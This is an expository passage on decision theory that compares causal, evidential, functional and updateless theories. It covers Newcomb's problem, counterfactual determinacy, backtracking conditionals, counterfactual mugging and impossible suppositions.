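The objections so far all assume that the conditionals have the probabilities the formula needs. That assumption depends on counterfactual determinacy, as does Bacon's result. Gallow gives an example of what goes wrong without it. Suppose you may pay $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. Taking the bet means losing either $99 or $100. If there is no fact about which amount you would lose, "if you took the bet, you would lose $99" and "if you took the bet, you would lose $100" are both false in every world, so both have probability zero. The expected utility of the bet is then 0 × (−99) + 0 × (−100) = 0, the same as for declining it, so the formula permits taking it.

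Stalnaker's 1968 account avoids this result by assuming a single nearest world, where the coin lands one way or the other. Lewis thought that worlds could tie for nearest. On his account, "if Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian" is false, and so is "… Bizet would not have been Italian", since they might equally well both have been French. On an intermediate view, which Stalnaker discussed in 1980, "either the coin would have landed heads or it would have landed tails" is true, although neither half is true by itself. Gallow notes that this is not enough, because the formula requires one of the two conditionals to be true.

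In *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), Lewis replaced the conditionals with *dependency hypotheses*. A dependency hypothesis K is a full specification of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does. Her expected utility for A is then:

U(A) = the sum over hypotheses of P(K) × u(A and K)

Lewis took each K to be a set of conditionals about objective chances, one for each act. In the betting case, you are certain that if you took the bet, the chance of heads would be one half. Taking the bet is therefore worth 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × (−100) = −99.50, so you should decline.

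If determinacy does hold, Lewis's sum is equivalent to Stalnaker's. Each K then specifies one outcome for each act, and P(A > S) is the total probability of the hypotheses on which A would lead to S, so grouping the hypotheses by what A would lead to gives the original formula. However, the move to chances does not protect causal theorists from the collapse into evidential theory. Fusco's *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2017) showed that the argument for the collapse works equally well for conditionals about chances.

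Skyrms wanted to rely on unanalysed conditionals as little as possible. He let K be a full specification of the factors outside the agent's influence and C a specification of factors she may influence:

U(A) = the sum over K of P(K) × [the sum over C of P(C | K and A) × u(C and K and A)]

For a bet on a coin, K might be the coin's bias and C the way it lands. Skyrms uses ordinary conditional probability, but only after fixing everything the agent cannot affect, so the act can't provide misleading evidence about those things. Skyrms's K's may be more detailed than Lewis's. According to Gallow, the extra detail makes no difference as long as each K and the act together determine the chances, and the agent's conditional probabilities match those chances.

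Howard Sobel and Joyce kept Stalnaker's idea of moving probability between worlds but let it spread out. When the agent supposes A, the probability of a world need not all go to one nearest world. It may be divided among several worlds where A is true. If Pᴬ is the resulting distribution, then:

U(A) = the sum over worlds of Pᴬ(W) × u(W)

If you decline the bet in a world, half of that world's probability moves to a world where you take the bet and the coin lands heads, and half to one where you take it and the coin lands tails, so the result is again −99.50.

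| Version | What there must be a fact about |
|---|---|
| Conditionals about outcomes | Which outcome each act would have |
| Dependency hypotheses about chances | What chances each act would produce |
| Spread-out imaging | Neither |

Gallow proves that the imaging version agrees with Lewis's if there is a fact about the chances each act would produce, imaging spreads probability in line with those chances, and the agent has no special foreknowledge. Lewis's version agrees with Stalnaker's if each act would make some state certain. In Newcomb's problem, all three versions favour taking both boxes because the contents of the box are already settled.

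Lewis assumed, "not without misgivings", that there is always a fact about the chances. Joyce's counterexample is an additional child that you never have. He thinks that nothing about the actual world makes any answer reasonable about the chance that she would have become a dentist. For such cases he requires only that the probability of an outcome, on the supposition of the act, be no lower than the agent's expectation of the chance it would have, and no higher than 1 minus the agent's expectation of the chance that it would fail to occur. If the agent is certain that there are no such chances, these limits are 0 and 1, which exclude nothing. The imaging version thus avoids the absurd score of zero but may give the agent little guidance about which number to use instead.

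### Whether the theory is about causes

Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that the theory built on conditionals is different from causal decision theory, and better. He favours the version in the letter. In one of his cases, you want a window broken, and someone else has just thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw your own rock, which takes some effort, it will knock the other one aside and break the window. Your throw would cause the result you want, but the window will break whether you throw or not. If you value the broken window at 100 and the effort at −1, the letter's formula gives 99 for throwing and 100 for standing still. Hedden acknowledges that every existing version of causal decision theory also implies that you should not throw. He objects that this does not fit the theory's guiding idea, which he takes to be that one should judge acts by how likely they are to cause good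 results.

Gallow replies that this was never the guiding idea. He distinguishes causing something from influencing whether it happens. Your throw would cause the window to break, but whether you throw makes no difference to whether it breaks. Causal decision theorists tell agents to attend to what they can influence. Gallow admits that the founders sometimes wrote loosely, as when Lewis opened his 1981 paper by talking of what will "tend to cause good results".

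Hedden also describes someone who enjoys walking for its own sake. He suggests that a causal theorist must ignore the value of the walk, since an act does not cause itself. Gallow answers with a calculation in which dinner will end with cake or jello, each equally likely whether or not the person walks. Walking is worth 4 with cake and 2 with jello, and sitting at home is worth 2 with cake and 0 with jello. Lewis's formula gives the walk 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 and sitting at home 1. The value of the walk counts because Lewis assigns utilities to combinations of act and hypothesis, not to the hypothesis alone.

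Gallow's account of what the founders held is better supported. All of them except Skyrms stated their theories in terms of conditionals, and Skyrms accepted a conditional formulation given his own analysis of conditionals. Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce preferred the word "causal" partly because they wanted to include colleagues who explained causal influence in some other way. Hedden is right that "do what causes good results" is a poor summary, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point. The main remaining disagreement is about cases like the coin. Hedden thinks that if there is no fact about how it would land, there is also no fact about the chance it would have, so anyone who gives up determinacy should follow Sobel and Joyce instead of Lewis.

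The theory would still involve causation without the word "causal" because its conditionals have to be read in a particular way. A woman who has taken both boxes and found $1,000 might say, "If I had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and I would be rich." Gallow observes that many people can hear this as true. The letter's formula favours taking both boxes only if this conditional is false, and the natural reason for calling it false is that her choice does not influence the forecast.

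## What should be held fixed when an act is supposed

### Two readings of "if I took one box"

A woman who takes both boxes, finds only $1,000 and says that taking one box would have made her rich is using English correctly. Her statement is a *backtracking* conditional, which is read so that a different act implies a different past. Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, used such conditionals to argue for taking one box.

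Suppose that she is about to take both boxes and that the predictor has foreseen this. In any world where she takes one box instead, either the forecast is the same and wrong, or it is different and right. In the letter, Stalnaker assumes the first, so the million is equally probable whichever act she chooses. On the backtracking reading, if the forecast is actually right, it is also right in the nearest world where she acts differently. With the 90% predictor, the million would then be there with probability 0.9 if she took one box and 0.1 if she took both. Changing only the reading of "if" therefore makes Stalnaker's formula give the same values as Jeffrey's rule, $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both.

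Causal theorists accept that people use the backtracking reading, but they reply that it is the wrong one for deciding what to do, because the forecast has already been made. In *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, Dorst reports the complaint that taking only one box "in no way brings it about" that the million is there.

The causal reading is hard to state if the laws of nature are deterministic, because the laws and the early state of the universe then together settle what the agent does. If she had chosen differently, either something would have broken the laws or the early universe would have been different. Gallow points out in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* that standard theories of conditionals have to accept one or the other, and that either causes trouble for causal decision theory. For example, an agent who thought the early universe would have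 been different if she had chosen differently might try to win a bet about the early universe through her choice. Gallow prefers to hold fixed whatever is causally independent of the choice, including both the laws and the early universe. But a one-boxer will ask why causal independence should determine what is held fixed.

*Two-boxing is irrational* presses this objection by observing that, if the woman is going to take both boxes, causal theorists must deny that the predictor would have foreseen her taking only one if she had done so, even if the predictor is never wrong. The paper doubts that English conditionals work this way. But English usage doesn't settle the matter, because it allows both readings, and anyone who prefers the causal reading on the ground that only influence matters to choice is assuming causal decision theory.

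Ordinary cases give causal theorists some support. "If the barometer had read lower, a storm would have been coming" is true on a backtracking reading, yet nobody tries to prevent a storm by pushing the needle up. But moving the needle by hand breaks the link between the barometer and the weather, whereas the predictor will probably have foreseen whatever the woman does. The philosopher John Martin Fischer tried to avoid the dispute by arguing that a two-boxer can accept the backtracking conditionals and still appeal to dominance. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, argues that this fails. It certainly fails for anyone who uses the letter's formula, since those conditionals make the expected payoff of taking one box $799,000 higher.

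### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers often appeal to results instead. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells imagines two people who face the problem once a month. Eva takes one box and nearly always gets $1,000,000, while Casey takes both and nearly always gets $1,000. One-boxers ask why Casey is so much poorer if Casey is the rational one. Lewis (1981) took the title of a paper from this challenge. In *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (2012), Ahmed and Price call it the best-known argument for evidential decision theory.

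One-boxers assume their conclusion if they argue that taking one box has the higher expected return and that rational people maximise expected return, because, as Wells notes, "expected return" here is just Jeffrey's quantity. He thinks they do better to argue that Eva's rationality is the best explanation of her wealth.

Two-boxers answer that the problem rewards irrationality or, more carefully, that Eva and Casey do not have equal opportunities. Wells illustrates this with an observer who fills the opaque box for people who seem to have blue eyes. A blue-eyed agent who takes one box leaves $1,000 behind every month but still ends up far richer than a green-eyed agent who takes both. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might scan brains for some property that one-boxers tend to have. Eva then nearly always faces a full box and Casey an empty one, and Casey could not have done better with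 an empty box. In a dialogue in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer concludes that the sign of rationality is how much wealth people create in the long run, not how much they have.

The evidentialist reply concerns what "could not have done better" means. Ahmed, in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, compares Casey with the man in Harry Frankfurt's well-known examples. The man does something of his own accord, unaware that someone who can predict his choices would have forced him to do it if he had been going to do anything else. Many philosophers say that he had no opportunity to do otherwise. Yet the predictor foresaw that he would need no forcing, and so was not going to interfere. The man lacks the opportunity only if the prediction would have changed with his choice. But if predictions can change with choices, Casey did have an opportunity to get the million. Ahmed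 concludes that nobody can consistently defend Casey like this and also accept the usual description of Frankfurt's examples. A two-boxer can avoid the inconsistency by rejecting that description. Many people find the description attractive, but few would give up their view of Newcomb's problem to keep it.

Wells also turns the challenge against evidentialists, using a game in which a fair coin gives everyone the same opportunities. Heads puts a $6,000 cheque in a box, and tails puts in a $4,000 bill. The agent can take the box for nothing or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has forecast which she will do and has set a light:

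- on, if the box holds the cheque and the forecast is that she will take it for nothing
- off, if the box holds the bill and the forecast is that she will pay
- on or off at random in the other two cases

She may look at the light before deciding, or pay $2,000 to avoid looking. Suppose the predictor is perfect. If she sees that the light is on, paying for the box is proof that it holds the cheque, so by Jeffrey's rule paying is worth $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000. Taking the box for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the bill and is worth about $2,667. If the light is off, paying is worth about −$3,667 and taking the box for free −$4,000. An evidentialist will therefore pay for the box whatever she sees, and if she knows this beforehand, she expects to lose $2,000 by looking. She does better to pay the $2,000 fee and then take the box for free, which loses her $1,000 on average, including the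 fee. A causalist looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever she sees, and gains $1,000 on average.

Arntzenius had tried to construct such a case earlier, but Ahmed and Price found a flaw in it, and Wells agrees that it fails. Ahmed also replies to Wells in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, where he argues that one can turn Wells's example into four decision problems, and that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in all four.

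### Supposing a different output

Functional decision theory (FDT) offers a reason to think that Eva's advantage is unlike having blue eyes. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) compares an agent and a good predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both calculators work, both show 7,336 when someone enters 6,288 + 1,048. Neither display causes the other, but it makes no sense to imagine the sum coming out differently on only one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares think of a choice as the output of a procedure that turns beliefs and desires into decisions. An accurate predictor has a model of this procedure that produces the same output. So when the woman supposes that she takes one box, she should suppose that her procedure has this output wherever anyone runs or models it.

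The resulting formula is very close to the letter's. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, start from the sum of P(A > S) times the utility of doing A in S, and then replace the supposition:

U(A) = the sum over states of P(my procedure outputs A > S) × u(A and S)

The letter's influence here seems to be indirect. Yudkowsky and Soares say they draw their general formula from Gibbard and Harper. Their references include a paper by Lewis that *Ifs* reprints, but nothing by Stalnaker. The notes to a manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* cite Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, and Joyce, but not Stalnaker.

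In Newcomb's problem, FDT gives the same result as evidential decision theory, because the probability of the million changes with the supposed output. The values are again $900,000 and $101,000. In the smoking case, FDT gives the same result as causal decision theory, because a gene or lesion does not model anyone's reasoning and so stays the same when the agent supposes a different output.

Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction with a thought experiment. Before the forecast, a causal theorist would bind herself to take one box, because doing so would cause a favourable forecast. She would not bind herself to give up smoking, because that would not affect the lesion. So the two cases must differ in some way that matters to decisions. A causal theorist can agree but add that the difference stops mattering once the predictor has made the forecast.

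The smoking case is awkward for FDT too. The lesion works by making people like smoking, so an agent who doesn't know whether she has it doesn't know what she wants, or which procedure she is running. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that smoking is still better, by $1,000 (the value of smoking) times the probability that she has the lesion. But they call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it, partly because an evidentialist can use the tickle defence to justify smoking.

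They prefer an example in which self-knowledge is no help. An agent has heard a rumour that termites are about to cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, writes to ask her for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. Once she has the letter, paying is proof that she has no termites, so by Jeffrey's rule she should pay, even though paying does not remove termites.

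| | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Smoking (without the tickle defence) | Abstain | Smoke | Smoke |
| Termite letter | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |

Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that dominance favours taking both boxes, because taking both is better in every state only if one holds the forecast fixed while changing the choice. They liken this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3,159 while the sum is still 7,336. If one instead holds fixed that the forecast nearly always matches the choice, changing from one box to both makes the woman poorer. On their view, every way of supposing an act has its own version of dominance, so dominance gives no neutral way to choose between theories.

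Levinstein and Soares add a third destination to Death in Damascus. The man can climb Mount Olympus, at some expense, and if he dies there he gets to talk with the gods. Climbing is worth 500 if Death is on Olympus and −1 if Death is anywhere else. Each city is worth 0 if Death is there and 1,000 if not. Either city is better than Olympus wherever Death has gone, so by causal dominance the man should not climb. But Death predicts perfectly, so he will get 0 in either city and 500 on Olympus. Joyce's reply to Ahmed's coin example would apply here too, since whichever city the man picks, the other one would have saved him, but this seems a poor reason to give up a certain 500.

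Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that FDT still needs a more general account of when a forecast depends on the agent's procedure. They accept that a forecast based only on eye colour does not, even if eye colour predicts people's choices 99% of the time, so an agent who knows that the predictor works this way should take both boxes. Yet they hold that Death's appointment book does depend on the man's procedure, provided he thinks the book reliable. Reliability can't be enough for dependence, because the eye-colour forecast is reliable too. The forecast from Wells's brain scan would depend on the agent's procedure if the scan detects the reasoning itself, but not if it detects something that merely accompanies the reasoning.

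### Choosing a policy before the evidence

If a different output can change the forecast, it can also change what the agent sees. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor put $1,000,000 in one of them only if it forecast that the agent would take just that box on seeing the money. She sees the million. Under both the evidential and causal rules, she should take both boxes, because she would get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares think she should take only the box with the million. If her procedure's output on seeing the million were "both boxes", the predictor would probably have foreseen this, and she would probably be looking at an empty box. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the output "one box" has an expected value of about $990,000, and "both boxes" about $11,000. Her reasoning therefore doesn't hold the contents of the box fixed, even though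 she can see them.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) grew out of a similar case on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. In March 2009 Vladimir Nesov posted *Counterfactual Mugging*, in which Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying costs you $100. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, evidential and causal agents then refuse, although before the toss they would have seen the value of agreeing.

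Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted that August, describes an agent that pays in the mugging. Dai asks how to program an AI to make decisions, and treats the world as a larger program that contains the AI. Given an input, the AI works out what would happen for each output it might return, and picks the output with the highest expected utility. It uses its original probabilities throughout, even for possibilities that the input seems to rule out, so heads and tails each keep a probability of 0.5. If the AI starts with $100, paying is worth 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050, and refusing is worth $100. Dai's post cites none of the literature on causal decision theory, so there is no sign in it that the letter influenced him.

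Dai revised the theory in February 2010 so that the agent chooses a whole policy, meaning an output for every possible input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, calculates a policy's value by multiplying each possible history's probability under that policy by its utility and summing the results. The revision matters when copies of an agent have to coordinate. Suppose one copy sees the number 1, another sees 2, and they win a prize only if they give different answers. The policy "A on seeing 1, B on seeing 2" wins, but a copy that considers only its own number has no reason to prefer either answer. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT that selects policies.

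A reader of Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Since a policy of paying gains $4,950 if Omega exists and loses $10,000 if No-mega does, an updateless agent should pay only if she originally thought Omega more than about twice as probable as No-mega. She does not update these probabilities when she meets Omega, so whether she should pay depends on opinions she may never have had reason to form. Even if she has those opinions, it is hard to see why someone who knows the coin landed tails should pay for a benefit she knows she will not get. Nesov ended his post by asking whether paying counts as "winning". The LessWrong article answers that an AI whose later choices conflict with its earlier plans has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky.

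### Supposing the impossible

Both FDT and UDT need conditionals that Stalnaker's 1968 account cannot provide. A fixed procedure with a fixed input has its output by necessity, just as 6,288 + 1,048 is necessarily 7,336. If the woman's procedure in fact outputs "both boxes", it outputs "one box" in no possible world, so there is no nearest world where it does. Every conditional that begins "If it output 'one box'" then counts as true. The conditional that ends "the million would be there" has probability 1, and so does the one that ends "the million would not be there". The formula gives one box a value of 1 × $1,000,000 + 1 × $0 = $1,000,000. Dividing the first outcome into "the million is there and it rains" and "the million is there and it stays dry" raises the value to $2,000,000. The letter excludes this "absurd case" at the start.

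In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares said that FDT's main drawback compared with causal decision theory was the lack of a satisfactory account of such conditionals. Their formula assumes that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on her procedure's output. Causal theorists can use a similar graph of causes and effects, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl had explained how to work out that graph from observation and experiment. Nobody had done the same for FDT's graph. In 2020 Levinstein and Soares still knew of no full theory of these conditionals, or of when two procedures are similar enough for their outputs to vary together. Dai assumed that the AI has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for such questions.

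Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the mathematician does not know whether the conjecture is false, while an agent who has worked out that her procedure outputs "one box" must still ask what would happen if it output "both boxes".

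She might instead suppose something possible, such as that she is running a different procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares considered this and found that it does not help, because the predictor modelled the procedure she actually has. Supposing only that she has a different one does not change the forecast. To change it, she must also suppose that the predictor's model of her actual procedure gives a different output, which is again impossible. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee's report on their paper, Schwarz objects that they give no way to calculate probabilities on an impossible supposition and suggests using a contingent one. Any replacement would have to change the forecast in Newcomb's problem without changing whether the smoker has the lesion.
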